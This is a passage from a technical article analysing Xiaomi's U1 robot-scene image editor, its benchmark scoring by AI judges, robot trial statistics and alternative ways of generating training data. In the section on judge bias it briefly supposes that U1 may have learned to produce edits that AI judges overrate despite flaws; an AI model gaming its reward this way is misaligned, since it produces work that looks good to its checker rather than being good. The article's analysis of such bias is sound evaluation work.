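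Recent work on ordinary pictures gives some reason for caution about these scores. In *From Evaluation to Evolution*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) show edits that scored high on existing benchmarks despite visible errors. They argue that a judge giving one broad rating can put too much weight on a striking change and overlook that the edit left out something requested or altered something it shouldn't have.

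The researchers' own benchmark, WeGenEditBench, has 2,740 cases, each with a checklist that splits the request into items the judge can verify separately, most often six to ten for a single picture. For each item, the judge must write down what it sees and how many points to deduct before giving broader ratings. Three trained experts audit a random 10% of the cases. If they correct a checklist, the researchers rate every model again on that case.

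In one example, an editor produced the silver boots in a request but left a ceramic ornament unchanged. The judge gave it 5 out of 5 for preservation and for visual quality, 2 for carrying out the request and 0 on a check specific to that type of edit. A plain average of the first three ratings would be 4.0. He and colleagues give carrying out the request a weight of 60% and the other two 20% each, then subtract a penalty for the specific check:

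0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 − (5 − 0) / 4 = 1.95

The same observations therefore produce either a good score or a poor one, depending on the formula.

WeGenEditBench doesn't show how well AI models judge geometry across views. Some of its cases have two to four input images, but each image supplies something different, such as a person's face or a product, rather than another camera's view of the same table. To check whether a robot edit is consistent, a judge has to work out how the cameras are placed and whether the wrist and head views show the mug in the same spot on the table. It could easily detect that a mug is missing from one view but miss a three-centimetre error in its position.

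A tester could measure this with three unedited photographs of the same moment, which should get full marks for consistency. The tester would shift the apple in one of them by one centimetre, then two, then five, and record when the judge lowers its score. If the score drops only at five centimetres, the judge is missing errors large enough to make a grasp fail.

The choice of judge could bias the ranking in either direction. Gemini 4 Argon and Nano Banana 2.1 both come from Google, and if the judge overrates pictures from a related model, U1's real lead is larger than 0.04. But Xiaomi rewarded U1 during training for following instructions and keeping the views consistent, which the judge also rated. If a similar AI model supplied those rewards, U1 may have learned to make edits that such models rate highly, including edits with flaws they tend to miss.

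### Measuring positions directly

For U0, Xiaomi's researchers measured the geometry with software. In the 300-sample test of redrawing scenes from depth maps, U0 matched the recorded depths and object regions much better than GPT-Image-2.0 did. The researchers also used a program that traces edges. The test's remaining measures point the same way:

| Comparison with the recorded images | U0, easy | U0, hard | GPT-Image-2.0, easy | GPT-Image-2.0, hard |
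|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth error, as a share of the recorded depth | 16% | 17% | 44% | 40% |
| Depth error after ignoring overall scale | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Agreement of edges (1 is perfect) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Recall of object regions (1 is perfect) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The second line allows for the fact that a single image gives only a rough idea of overall distance. In its usual form, the measure is

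√(mean(dᵢ²) − mean(dᵢ)²)

where dᵢ is the difference between the logarithms of the two depths at pixel i. If everything in the generated image is 10% too far away, all the dᵢ are equal and the error is zero. U0's error of 0.14 would then correspond to typical errors of about 15% in how far away things are relative to each other.

Even U0's edge scores are low. The program marks an edge wherever brightness changes sharply, and on the easy samples only 23% of the recorded edges reappeared in U0's images. Many of them should have disappeared, because a new cloth has a new pattern and a new lamp casts different shadows. But the outline of a gripper should stay exactly where it was, and a score for the whole picture doesn't separate edges that should change from edges that should stay. Measuring only the edges of the arms and the objects they handle would be more informative.

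Software of this kind can detect shifts that a judge might overlook. Suppose an editor redraws an eight-centimetre-wide apple one visual token to the side in the head view. That is the 3.6-centimetre shift that makes the recorded grasp miss. A judge may still see an apple next to a bag, but the overlap between the apple's old and new outlines drops to about 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

The measurements of depth, edges and outline also have limits. A mug that is red in the head view and blue in a wrist view can score perfectly on all three, though a judge would probably notice the mismatch at once. An editor that returned the original photographs unchanged would also get perfect marks for geometry. When the instruction is to move or remove an object, the original images no longer show where everything should be. A good test of U1 would therefore use a judge to check that the edit happened and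 software to check that nothing else moved.

People and the software preferred the same model. Xiaomi Robotics reports that annotators preferred U0's transferred scenes to GPT-Image-2.0's for 82.0% of the easy samples and 79.3% of the hard ones, which fits 123 and 119 out of 150. But the gap between these two models was very wide, so the agreement doesn't show that people or software could tell whether U1 or Nano Banana 2.1 is better.

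Despite this result, GPT-Image-2.0 is a good general image editor. It came first among 15 model configurations on the single-image part of WeGenEditBench, with 4.076 out of 5. Xiaomi had trained U0 to turn depth maps into robot scenes, a task OpenAI's model may never have been trained on. GPT-Image-2.0's depth errors were even slightly smaller on the hard samples than on the easy ones, as one might expect if it made little use of the maps. A high score for general editing evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will preserve a robot scene's geometry.

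U0's figures don't apply to U1, because U1 works from colour images instead of depth maps. U1 might preserve edges much better because it can copy them, or it might shift objects more because it has no depth map to follow. Since U1's weights are public, an outside researcher could find out by having U1 and Nano Banana 2.1 change the tablecloth in the same open recordings, then measuring in centimetres how far each moved the grippers and the fruit.

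## What happened when robots trained on edited data

Image measurements can only suggest whether an edited recording is good enough to learn from. Xiaomi tested this more directly by training a robot on edited recordings and counting how often it completed five two-armed tasks: shelving books, boxing a phone, storing condiment bottles, bagging fruit and charging earbuds. The researchers had one to eight hours of demonstrations for each task. They trained one version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on the demonstrations alone and another on the demonstrations plus copies edited by U1. According to 快科技, they compared the two versions in 120 trials on a real robot.

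### Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as the test policy

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has two parts. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network then combines the results with the robot state and produces an action chunk, a short run of consecutive movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes versions with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters.

The smaller network uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into movements over several steps. In training, the computer blends the recorded actions a with random noise ε:

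a_τ = τ a + (1 − τ) ε

τ ranges from 0, which is pure noise, to almost 1. The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded actions, a − ε. On the robot, it starts from pure noise and moves a fifth of the way along its predicted direction, five times in a row. This suits tasks with more than one good solution. If operators pass a paper bag on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a network that minimises squared error tends towards the average, which goes straight into the bag. A flow-matching network can settle on one side.

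Each action is a change from the hand's current pose, such as "two centimetres forward". The same movement therefore has the same numbers wherever the hand is, and the policy has to work out from the images where the apple is relative to the gripper.

Xiaomi trained the policy in two stages before any of the five tasks. The first stage used the 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers. Another Alibaba model wrote a description of each short clip, which took about two weeks in total. The second stage taught the policy to control robot arms and follow commands. It used about 10,000 hours of data, including more than 7,200 from Xiaomi's own robots in a range of homes.

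Xiaomi's researchers tested a 5.1-billion-parameter version of the policy, trained on about 20,000 hours in the first stage, on four household jobs such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa. After both stages, it succeeded in 75% of trials in unseen environments, with objects it had not trained on and no further tuning. A version that skipped the first stage succeeded in 26%. 量子位's *人形机器人开始拼真活，光跑跳翻跟头的路子走不远了* (2026) describes a later trial in apartments for Xiaomi's staff, where a robot running Xiaomi-Robotics-1 did more than 50 jobs in three rooms, including sweeping and clearing cups. The article gives no success rate.

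The second stage included the four household jobs, so the policy had already trained on them in many homes. But it had only a few hours of recordings for each task in the U1 test. That may explain much of the gap between 75% and 11.1%, though the tests also differed in difficulty.

### The results on five tasks

The edited copies had new tablecloths, lighting and clutter but kept the original actions. They were used in the last round of training, when the policy learns the new task. Le Fil Robotique calls this co-training, meaning the policy learns from original and edited images in the same run. Neither Le Fil Robotique nor Goodtech reports how many edited copies were made of each recording.

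| Setting | Measure | Demonstrations only | With edited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen, all five tasks | Success | 11.1% (5 of 45) | 82.2% (37 of 45) |
| Unseen, all five tasks | Progress | 48.3% | 93.6% |
| Unseen, condiment bottles | Success | 0% (0 of 9) | 88.9% (8 of 9) |
| Unseen, bagging fruit | Success | 0% (0 of 9) | 88.9% (8 of 9) |
| Unseen, other three tasks together | Success | 18.5% (5 of 27) | 77.8% (21 of 27) |
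| Familiar, all five tasks | Success | 66.7% (10 of 15) | 86.7% (13 of 15) |

凤凰网科技 and 快科技 report percentages, but the counts can be worked out if Xiaomi ran the same number of trials for each task. In that case, the 120 trials split into 12 for each version on each task. With 12 or fewer trials, 88.9% must mean 8 out of 9, so nine of the 12 trials took place in unseen environments and three in familiar ones. All the other percentages also match whole numbers of trials under this split.

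The row for the other three tasks comes from subtraction. Shelving books, boxing a phone and charging earbuds account for all five of the original version's successes and 21 of the 37 with edited copies. The split of those 21 among the three tasks is unclear, so the robot could have succeeded in as few as three of nine trials on one task if it succeeded in every trial on the other two.

Robots trained with edited copies succeeded in 16 of 18 trials on the condiment and fruit tasks, which had only one hour of demonstrations each, and in 21 of 27 trials on the other three tasks. This doesn't show that extra hours are useless, because the gap is small enough to be chance, and plugging in or seating an earbud needs more precision than dropping an apple into a bag.

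Training on the edited copies also reduced the drop in success rate when the robot moved to an unseen environment, from 55.6 percentage points to 4.5.

### What 45 trials can establish

A success rate from a few dozen trials is only an estimate. For a measured rate p from n trials, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. It works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1.

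| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen, demonstrations only (5 of 45) | 11.1% | 5% to 23% |
| Unseen, with edited copies (37 of 45) | 82.2% | 69% to 91% |
| One-hour task, demonstrations only (0 of 9) | 0% | 0% to 30% |
| One-hour task, with edited copies (8 of 9) | 88.9% | 57% to 98% |
| Familiar, demonstrations only (10 of 15) | 66.7% | 42% to 85% |
| Familiar, with edited copies (13 of 15) | 86.7% | 62% to 96% |

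The intervals for the two unseen averages are far apart. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 53 to 82 points, so chance in the trials can't explain it.

The results for single tasks are much less precise. The original policy may sometimes succeed at fruit bagging despite scoring 0%, because a policy with a true success rate of 30% would still fail nine times in a row about 4% of the time. The policy that scored 88.9% could fail two times in five or almost never, and a company would need to know which before deciding whether to leave a robot unattended.

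In familiar settings, the improvement was three extra successes. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 39% of the time, so the test doesn't show that edited copies help where the room stays the same.

These intervals assume that the trials are independent, which is probably too optimistic. In U0's robot test, Xiaomi repeated each of three layouts three times. If the nine unseen trials of each U1 task followed the same plan, a lamp that hid the apple's edge in one trial would probably also hide it in the other two trials with that layout. If the correlation between trials in the same layout is 0.5, the 45 trials carry about as much information as 22 or 23 independent ones, and the interval for 82.2% widens to about 62% to 93%, which is still far above 11.1%.

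Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can produce policies of different quality. The intervals above describe only the particular policies that Xiaomi tested, and more trials of those policies wouldn't show how much the result varies between training runs. To measure that, the researchers would have to train each version several times.

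People also set up the tables and judged the outcomes. An operator who knows which policy is running might unintentionally place the apples a little more conveniently for one of them. Running the two versions in random order, without telling the operator which is which, would prevent this. Neither 凤凰网科技 nor 快科技 mentions such a precaution, but slightly better placement could not produce a difference of 32 successes in 45 trials.

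### Where the failed attempts stopped

The robot without edited data completed almost half the steps on average but finished only one task in nine. Because a success counts as 100% progress, the average for the failures alone can be worked out:

(45 × 48.3% − 5 × 100%) / 40 ≈ 42%

The same calculation gives about 64% for the eight failures of the version trained on edited data. That version failed less often and got further when it did fail.

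Success rates magnify differences in how reliable each step is, because one failed step makes the whole task fail. In a task with five equally hard steps, a success rate of 11.1% would require each step to work 64% of the time, and 82.2% would require 96%.

That simple model predicts about 32% progress for the original version, below the 48.3% it achieved. The robot's failures must therefore have come later in the tasks than they would if every step were equally hard. Clutter could be one reason, since a robot that bags all the fruit and then adds the power bank has done most of the required steps but still failed. The progress score depends heavily on how Xiaomi treated such cases, so the success rate is easier to interpret.

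### The smaller gain in simulation

Xiaomi also tested edited data in simulation, where the success rate outside the training conditions rose from 4.4% to 16.3%. Both figures come from an AI-written summary by Le Fil Robotique, but its figures for the real robot match those reported by 凤凰网科技.

Training on edited data almost quadrupled the success rate in simulation, but the simulated robot still failed five times out of six. The gain was 11.9 percentage points, compared with 71.1 on the real robot.

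One likely reason is that the simulated tasks were hard in any setting. Xiaomi reports that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had an average success rate of 74.5% on RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, but 13.93% on RoboDojo, which includes precise, long and memory-dependent tasks. That was still the best result on RoboDojo, where the next policy scored 8.80%. Le Fil Robotique doesn't name the simulator used in the U1 test. If it resembled RoboDojo, 16.3% could be close to the highest score that any change of tablecloth could produce.

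The missing number is the success rate F in familiar simulated settings. With it, one could calculate the share of the gap that the edits closed:

(16.3 − 4.4) / (F − 4.4)

The edits would have closed 76% of the gap if F were 20%, which would be a strong result, but only 17% if F were 75%. On the real robot, the edits closed 94% of the gap, using the 86.7% familiar result as F.

The simulated test may also have included changes that the edits didn't cover. RoboDojo's generalisation tasks vary the objects and their layout, and a new tablecloth in the training images doesn't teach a policy how to grip a cup with an unfamiliar handle. Results on VLABench, another simulation benchmark, suggest that new objects are harder for a policy than new textures. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that its policy, trained without U1, succeeded 75.6% of the time under familiar conditions, 62.6% with new textures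 and 53.0% with new categories of object.

The edited images could have been a poor match for the simulator. U1 starts from Emu3.5, which learned mostly from real video, so its edits may have made a simulated table look slightly more like a photograph. If so, the policy trained on images unlike those in the test.

Xiaomi could use simulation to tell these explanations apart. A simulator can replay a recorded movement with a different cloth or lamp and render it perfectly, without shifting the apple. Training on those renderings would show how much success a flawless change of appearance can bring. If the result were also about 16%, the limit would lie in the tasks, whereas 50% would mean that U1's edits were at fault.

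### U0's test with another policy

Xiaomi had run a similar experiment with U0 in July, using Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy. The three tasks were storing earphones, folding a towel and packing a box. For each task, the researchers collected about 40 hours of demonstrations and added about 40 hours of copies that U0 had redrawn with new backgrounds, lighting and textures. They then trained two policies for each task that differed only in their mix of training data.

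A robot with two six-jointed arms then attempted each task under two sets of conditions. The first used tablecloths from the demonstrations and ordinary laboratory lighting. The second used new cloths, often with busier patterns or shinier surfaces, and dim, coloured or moving light, including light from a disco ball. Each policy had nine trials under each set of conditions, three for each of three layouts. There were 108 trials in all.

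*Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* gives two different descriptions of the main result. Its abstract reports that the "success rate" outside the training conditions rose from 36.9% to 63.2%. The section on the experiment names progress as the only measure:

Progress = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ / K

K is the number of ordered steps in the task, ℓᵢ is the number the robot completed in trial i before its first failure, and N is the number of trials, which is nine. The earphone-storing task has eight steps, from grasping the case to closing the lid and putting it down. A robot that stores one earbud and drops the other gets partial credit, even though it failed to complete the task.

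The 36.9% and 63.2% figures almost certainly measure average progress through the tasks rather than success rate. 辛, who reported on U0's release, also describes the 26.3-point gain as progress. The three tasks together had 27 trials per version, and no whole number of successes out of 27 gives either figure. The nearest are 10 and 17, which give 37.0% and 63.0%. Each full success counts as 100% in the average, so the success rate with U0's data can't have been higher than 63.2% and was probably lower.

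The proper comparison with U1 is therefore between the progress figures.

| | U0's test | U1's test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
| Tasks | 3 | 5 |
| Demonstrations per task | About 40 hours | 1 to 8 hours |
| Unseen trials per version | 27 | 45 |
| Progress, demonstrations only | 36.9% | 48.3% |
| Progress, with edited copies | 63.2% | 93.6% |

U1's data recovered about 88% of the missing progress and U0's about 42%. The better editor may not explain the gap, because nearly everything else differed too. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had already beaten π0.5 at learning new tasks from little data, with 90% progress against 66%. The disco ball in U0's experiment may also have been a harsher test than anything in U1's. Edited data helped in both experiments despite the different policies, tasks and editing methods, so the U1 gain is unlikely to be specific to one policy.

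With 40 hours of demonstrations per task, at least five times what any U1 task had, π0.5 still completed little more than a third of the steps under new cloths and lights. The demonstrations varied the positions of the objects but not much of the scenery, and more hours of the same scenery evidently don't prepare a policy for a new room.

Under familiar conditions, U0's data made little difference and slightly reduced progress on some tasks. Xiaomi's researchers think this is because the policy has to use some of its capacity on images that add nothing new about the familiar scene. In the U1 test, however, success under familiar conditions rose. The U1 policy had only one hour of demonstrations, so it may still have been picking up accidental details of the recordings, which varied copies could discourage. With U0's 40 hours, the policy would be less prone to this in the first place. But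 the U1 improvement amounts to only three trials, so there may be no real difference between the two results.

### How the robots failed in U0's test

*Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* describes six typical failures. The robot failed to grasp an earbud under strongly coloured light, and in another trial it misjudged which way the earphone case was facing. It couldn't find the edges of a towel lying on a similar-looking cloth. It also gripped too little of an edge and unfolded a towel it had already folded. During box packing, it twice tried to pick up a spot of light.

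Both versions occasionally made mistakes like these. The version with U0's data was more likely to recover after a short detour, while the original version more often got stuck on the spot of light or made an error it couldn't undo. The researchers don't give counts for either behaviour.

Some of these failures would be difficult for any image editor to prevent. If a towel and a tablecloth look almost the same in all three views, the images barely contain the information the policy needs, and adding more low-contrast examples would not change that. The light spots look more fixable. An editor could paint coloured spots onto the table in the training images and leave the recorded actions unchanged. Moving spots need some care, because separately edited moments don't show the same spot travelling across the table.

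### How closely the edits matched the test

Xiaomi's fruit-bagging demonstration used the same three kinds of change that the researchers had edited into the training data, so it shows that edits help a policy handle the kinds of change they contain. It did not test other changes, such as a slightly higher table, a bumped head camera or a paper bag with a different opening, and the recorded actions might be wrong for some of those.

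"Unseen" also means absent from the recorded demonstrations. If the researchers knew the test would involve purple light and binder clips, they could have asked U1 for both, and the test scenes would then have been new only to the original policy. U0's randomly combined scene descriptions left less room for this. 凤凰网科技 and Goodtech don't describe how Xiaomi chose the instructions for U1. In a stricter test, the researchers would fix the editing instructions before someone else chose the cloths and lamps.

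Such tailoring could help a company that knows where its robot will work. An engineer could photograph the customer's table and use U1 to make matching edits. But the result would then apply to that table, and 82.2% would be a poor guide to how the robot would perform in a randomly chosen kitchen.

### Comparisons that would isolate U1's contribution

The reported experiment compares a policy trained with the edited data to one trained without it. 凤凰网科技 and 快科技 mention no third version of the policy. The large gain therefore shows that adding this data worked much better than adding nothing, but not how much of the gain required a 34-billion-parameter model.

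The alternative that takes the least computing time, almost none, is to randomly vary the colours and crop the edges of the original images during training. This might deal with much of the coloured-lamp problem. It can't add objects, such as a power bank, to the table, so it should help less with clutter. Many training programs do some of this by default, so Xiaomi's original version may already have had it. A fair comparison would include the settings used and results with stronger ones.

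Training time can also affect the comparison. If training makes a fixed number of passes through the dataset, adding edited copies also gives the policy more updates. Repeating the original images until both policies have had the same number of updates would rule out the extra training as the cause of any difference.

To measure U1's advantage over other editors, Xiaomi could give the same demonstrations to U0 and to Nano Banana 2.1, which nearly tied with U1 in the image test, and train a policy on each edited set. It could also train a policy on demonstrations in which U1 edited each camera view separately. If the robot did just as well with mismatched views, multi-view consistency would matter less for these tasks than Xiaomi supposes. A much worse result would be the best evidence yet for building a specialized model.

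Such comparisons need many more trials than Xiaomi ran. If a rival's data led to 70% success and U1's to 82%, researchers would need about 195 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 45 trials per policy, they could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 25 points or more. That was enough to compare training with and without U1's edits, but it would be too few trials to rank good editors.

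The most important question for a robotics company is whether U1's edits help more than spending the same money on new recordings. For fruit bagging, the company could train one policy on the original hour of recordings plus U1's edits, and another on the original hour plus as many new recordings as that money would buy, with the cloth, lamp and clutter changed every few minutes. It could then test both policies on a table that appears in neither one's training data.

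## Other ways to obtain varied robot training data

U1's edited copies changed the scenery but not the position of the apples or the path of the arm. Other sources of training data can also vary the layout, the movement or the task. They differ in where their actions come from, and some cost far more.

### Recording without a robot

People recorded the 100,000 hours of training data for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in kitchens, offices, shops and factories, using hand-held grippers with cameras attached. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi Robotics 1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, the collection contains 2.4 million recordings of more than 260 tasks, so the average recording lasts about two and a half minutes.

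The room, objects, layout and movement all change between recordings, and the gripper's path supplies the actions. But those actions come from a human arm moving the gripper, and a human arm can bend and reach in ways a robot arm can't. This is partly why Xiaomi-Robotics-1 needed its second training stage, mostly on robot data.

Skipping the hand-held data cut the policy's success rate on four household jobs from 75% to 26%. Xiaomi also tested smaller amounts of this data and gave every policy the same second stage of training.

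| Hand-held data in the first stage | Success in unseen environments |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours raised the success rate by 27 points, and the last 10,000 hours tested raised it by six. The rate was still rising at the end of the test, and Xiaomi sees no sign of saturation, but each doubling seems to add a little less. The test stopped at 20,000 hours to save computing time, so it doesn't measure what the other 80,000 hours contributed.

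The Decoder's headline fits Xiaomi's measurements of prediction error better than it fits the robots' success rates. The success rate rose 16 percentage points when the data quadrupled from 2,500 to 10,000 hours, and 18 points, from 61% to 79%, when the model quadrupled from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters.

More demonstrations of the task itself may help less. On four new tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1's success rate rose from 75% to 85% when total demonstration time increased from 36 hours to 144. With ten trials per task, that is 34 successes instead of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and successes at refilling a printer fell from seven to six.

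### Simulating the variation

A simulator has the exact position of every object, so it can swap the tablecloth, move the apple and still render three consistent camera views. It can also test whether the robot's actions still work in the changed scene. *DemoFlow* (Noh, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes how an older system, MimicGen, cuts several human demonstrations into segments that each involve one object. MimicGen shifts the segments to fit new object positions and keeps only the replays that succeed in the simulator. If a mug stood in the arm's path, the replay would fail and MimicGen would discard it. Editing a photograph provides no way to test the actions. Simulation can also supply new tasks, because other systems have a language model invent tasks, build the scenes and write code to solve them.

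RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots, can heavily randomise its scenes. *Open-HumanWAM* reports that a policy that learned its tasks only from plain scenes succeeded 92.1% of the time in plain scenes and 68.9% in randomised ones. An obvious remedy is to randomise the training scenes too, and rendering more variations, such as different tablecloths, takes no operator time.

Building simulated scenes takes a lot of work because someone has to model each object and its physics, and a crumpling paper bag is much harder to model than a box. Rendered images also differ from camera images, so a policy may do worse on a real robot than in the simulator. U0 generated realistic pictures of the AGIBOT G2 even though its training data showed that robot only in simulation. This suggests that developers could simulate the movement to get exact actions, then use an image model to make the frames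 look real.

### Repainting recordings

U1's approach goes back to at least 2023, when GenAug and Google's ROSIE used image generators to add new objects and backgrounds to robot recordings. Such methods have typically processed each frame and camera view separately. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer1, from 2025, instead generates whole videos that follow inputs such as depth maps.

*Augmentron* compares processing times for half an hour of recordings from four cameras on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. RoboEngine, in the second row, repaints every frame separately.

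| Method | Processing time | GPU-hours per hour of recording |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentron | 0.47 hours | 7 |
| RoboEngine | 8.14 hours | 130 |
| Cosmos-Transfer1 | 23.79 hours | 381 |

The Cosmos-Transfer1 figure is extrapolated from a one-camera run that took 10.31 hours. U1's estimated 393 GPU-hours, for three cameras at 30 frames a second, is similar, but it applies to the H20, a chip with much less computing power than the H100. Augmentron is fast because it reuses the same surroundings in every frame.

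Augmentron also reports a better-controlled robot test than the one Xiaomi reported for U1. It used 9.16 hours of demonstrations of three tasks: placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. One π0.5 policy was trained on the original recordings, and another on the same set with half of the recordings replaced by edited versions. With the edited recordings, success rose from 18.0% to 45.3% when there were unfamiliar objects on the table (150 trials per policy), and from 50.7% to 67.3% on a reflective steel surface. Extra training might explain U1's gain, but it can't explain this one, because both policies had the same amount of data and training.

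In longer training runs, the researchers added a comparison that needs no image generator. They applied one of five simple distortions to everything except the robot and the objects it handled. These are the success rates with unfamiliar objects on the table:

| Training data | Cup | Towel | Flower | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Augmentron | 74% | 80% | 44% | 66.0% |
| With RoboEngine | 60% | 86% | 14% | 53.3% |
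| With simple distortions | 62% | 88% | 6% | 52.0% |

The distortions did about as well as RoboEngine overall, and at least as well as Augmentron at folding towels. They were nearly useless on the flower task, so realistic surroundings may matter most when a task needs precision. Augmentron's advantage might also be partly due to its policy having 50% more data than the other two. Simple distortions might have produced part of the rise from 11.1% to 82.2% that 凤凰网科技 reports for U1.

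### Moving the objects and the actions together

DemoFlow can move the apple because it also edits the action. It works on a 3D point cloud, which depth cameras provide, rather than on photographs. For 200 of these points, it uses the flow, meaning where each point will be 25, 50, 75 and 100 time steps later. As a gripper carries an apple to a bag, the points on the apple flow towards the bag, while those on the table have no flow.

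An edit changes the path xᵢ(t) of each point i to

x′ᵢ(t) = Tᵢ,ₜ(xᵢ(t))

where Tᵢ,ₜ is a shift and rotation. To create a new layout, DemoFlow applies the same T to everything except the robot:

1. It shifts and rotates all the objects, together with their flow.
2. It leaves the robot's hands at their original starting positions.
3. It bends each hand's recorded path so that the hand meets the moved objects by the time it first touches them. From then on, the hand makes the same movements relative to the objects as before.

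If the scene moves five centimetres to the left, the hand drifts five centimetres left on its way to the apple and closes on it. But the apple and the bag move together, so the distance between them never changes.

Two other edits go beyond moving the whole scene. From a recording of someone opening a cabinet's middle drawer, DemoFlow can measure the offset to the top drawer and apply the same pull there, although nobody has demonstrated it. For a rope, it changes the starting shape and lets the change fade:

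X′(t) = X(t) + (1 − σ(t)) d

X(t) is the recorded position of the rope's points, and d is the change to the rope's starting shape. σ(t) rises from 0 to 1 as the rope's ends complete their movement, so the edited rope finishes in the same shape as the recorded one. A vision-language model names the new drawer in the instruction and writes a short program that rejects layouts the arms can't reach.

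The policy has two networks. One predicts the flow from the points, the instruction and the robot state. The other outputs the movement using only that flow and the robot state.

With one demonstration of each of 12 simulated two-armed tasks, the edits raised the average success rate from 21.1% to 73.1%. The version trained without edits also lacked some random variation used to train the other, so the edits may not account for the whole gain. In a separate comparison, training on one edited demonstration gave about the same success rate as training on 25 ordinary ones (74.0% and 73.3%). The test layouts differed from the recorded one by at most 30 degrees and 20 centimetres, which is within the range of the edits.

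Noh and colleagues then tried four tasks on a real two-armed robot, including hanging up a cable and pulling apart Lego bricks. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

| Demonstrations per task | Without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 71% |
| 10 | 13% | 86% |
| 25 | 35% | 94% |
| 50 | 59% | 90% |

The gain depends heavily on the policy. When Noh and colleagues trained PPI on the same kind of edits, its success rate fell from 26% to 5%. PPI also predicts how points will move, but it chooses its actions from everything it observes. Adding DemoFlow's examples to an ordinary VLA's training data could therefore help less than hoped.

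Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would also need camera images of each new layout. U1's move operation could in principle supply them by shifting the apple in all three views, while a calculation like DemoFlow's adjusts the hand's path. Both would have to place the apple in the same spot, to within about a centimetre. Some successors of DemoGen, an earlier point-based editor, already use video models to fill in the camera images.

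### Recovering actions from generated video

DemoFlow adapts a movement that someone has demonstrated, while a video generator can show one that nobody has performed. Like the videos that *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* describes, the generated clips don't include the robot's actions. Researchers usually add these with an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates the robot's action from two frames of a video.

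*FreeAct* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy in simulation. The robot succeeded 58% of the time when it replayed actions that the network had estimated from recorded clips, but never with clips from Wan 2.6, a general video generator. The arms in generated clips often bend or change shape in ways a rigid arm can't, and the network's estimates became incoherent because it had learned only from real arms. DreamGen, a method that first trains the generator on robot video, also scored 0%, so U0's training on robot recordings wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

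The gripper in such clips tends to move sensibly even when the arm behind it is distorted. FreeAct makes use of this by learning latent actions, a set of codes that describe the change between two frames:

1. An encoder compresses two frames of a robot video into a few codes from a fixed codebook. A decoder has to rebuild the second frame from the first frame and the codes, so the codes must capture what changed.
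2. Another decoder has to work out from the codes alone how the hand moved relative to the camera and how the gripper opened or closed. It learns from recordings with known camera positions, about 40% of the dataset.
3. A VLA learns to predict the codes for the next movement from the current image and the instruction.
4. Generated clips teach the VLA which codes fit the new setting. Recordings from the old setting, which include actions, teach it how to turn codes into movements.

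Without the second step, the codes can end up describing colours and textures. Mo and colleagues tested the codes by using a simple linear formula to predict the hand's movement from them. FreeAct's codes explained 76% of the variation in movement, compared with about 10% for those of two earlier methods.

In the last step, the generated clips and the recordings can pull the VLA's parameters in opposite directions. Let g_gen and g_src be the gradients from the clips and the recordings. When g_src · g_gen is negative, FreeAct replaces g_gen with

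g_gen − (g_src · g_gen / ‖g_src‖²) g_src

which removes the part that would undo what the recordings teach. Without this correction, the final success rate was only 26% instead of 57%.

The robot had learned to pinch thin edges, such as the rim of a bowl. In the new setting, it had to grasp a milk carton around its full width, with different lighting, table textures and robot colours. The original policy still tried to pinch the carton and knocked it over, succeeding in 2% of trials. After training on 20 generated clips for each of five tasks, it succeeded in 57%.

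Mo and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 choose up to five of the policy's best attempts at each task and trained the policy on those as well, which raised the average success rate to 74%. On one task, the generator had estimated the carton's distance incorrectly, and success rose from 8% to 52% once the policy trained on its own attempts. On another task, success fell from 82% to 56%. All the tests used a single simulated arm, so FreeAct's performance with two real arms and a paper bag is unknown.

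### Appearance, layout, motion and new tasks

| Method | Appearance | Layout | Motion | New tasks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held recording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | People's time |
| Simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Building realistic scenes |
| Repainting, as with U1 | Yes | Only clutter | No | No | GPU time |
| DemoFlow | Only object colours | Yes | Adapts a recorded motion | Close variants | Depth cameras and a special policy |
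| FreeAct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Related ones | Generating clips and retraining, with approximate actions |

The gaps in the table are a reason to combine methods. For fruit bagging, hand-held recordings could teach general skills, a method like DemoFlow could move the apples, and U1 could change the cloth and the lamp. In the U1 test, training on data from more than 1,700 settings was not enough on its own for Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

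*Open-HumanWAM* provides the best evidence that more data could make editing unnecessary. It trained a policy on 50,000 hours of first-person human video, using hand positions as actions. This raised the success rate from 2.5% to 67.5% on four real-robot tasks with new tablecloths and lighting. This gain is nearly as large as U1's for the same kinds of change, though the tasks and policies differed.

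In simulation, success outside the training conditions rose in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of video, and it rose faster when the added video also brought new tasks and scenes. On such a curve, repeating the gain made between 5,000 and 50,000 hours requires going to 500,000 hours. Most of the video came from the internet, where collecting it is much cheaper than paying operators, but the researchers had to discard about half of the original 104,000 hours.

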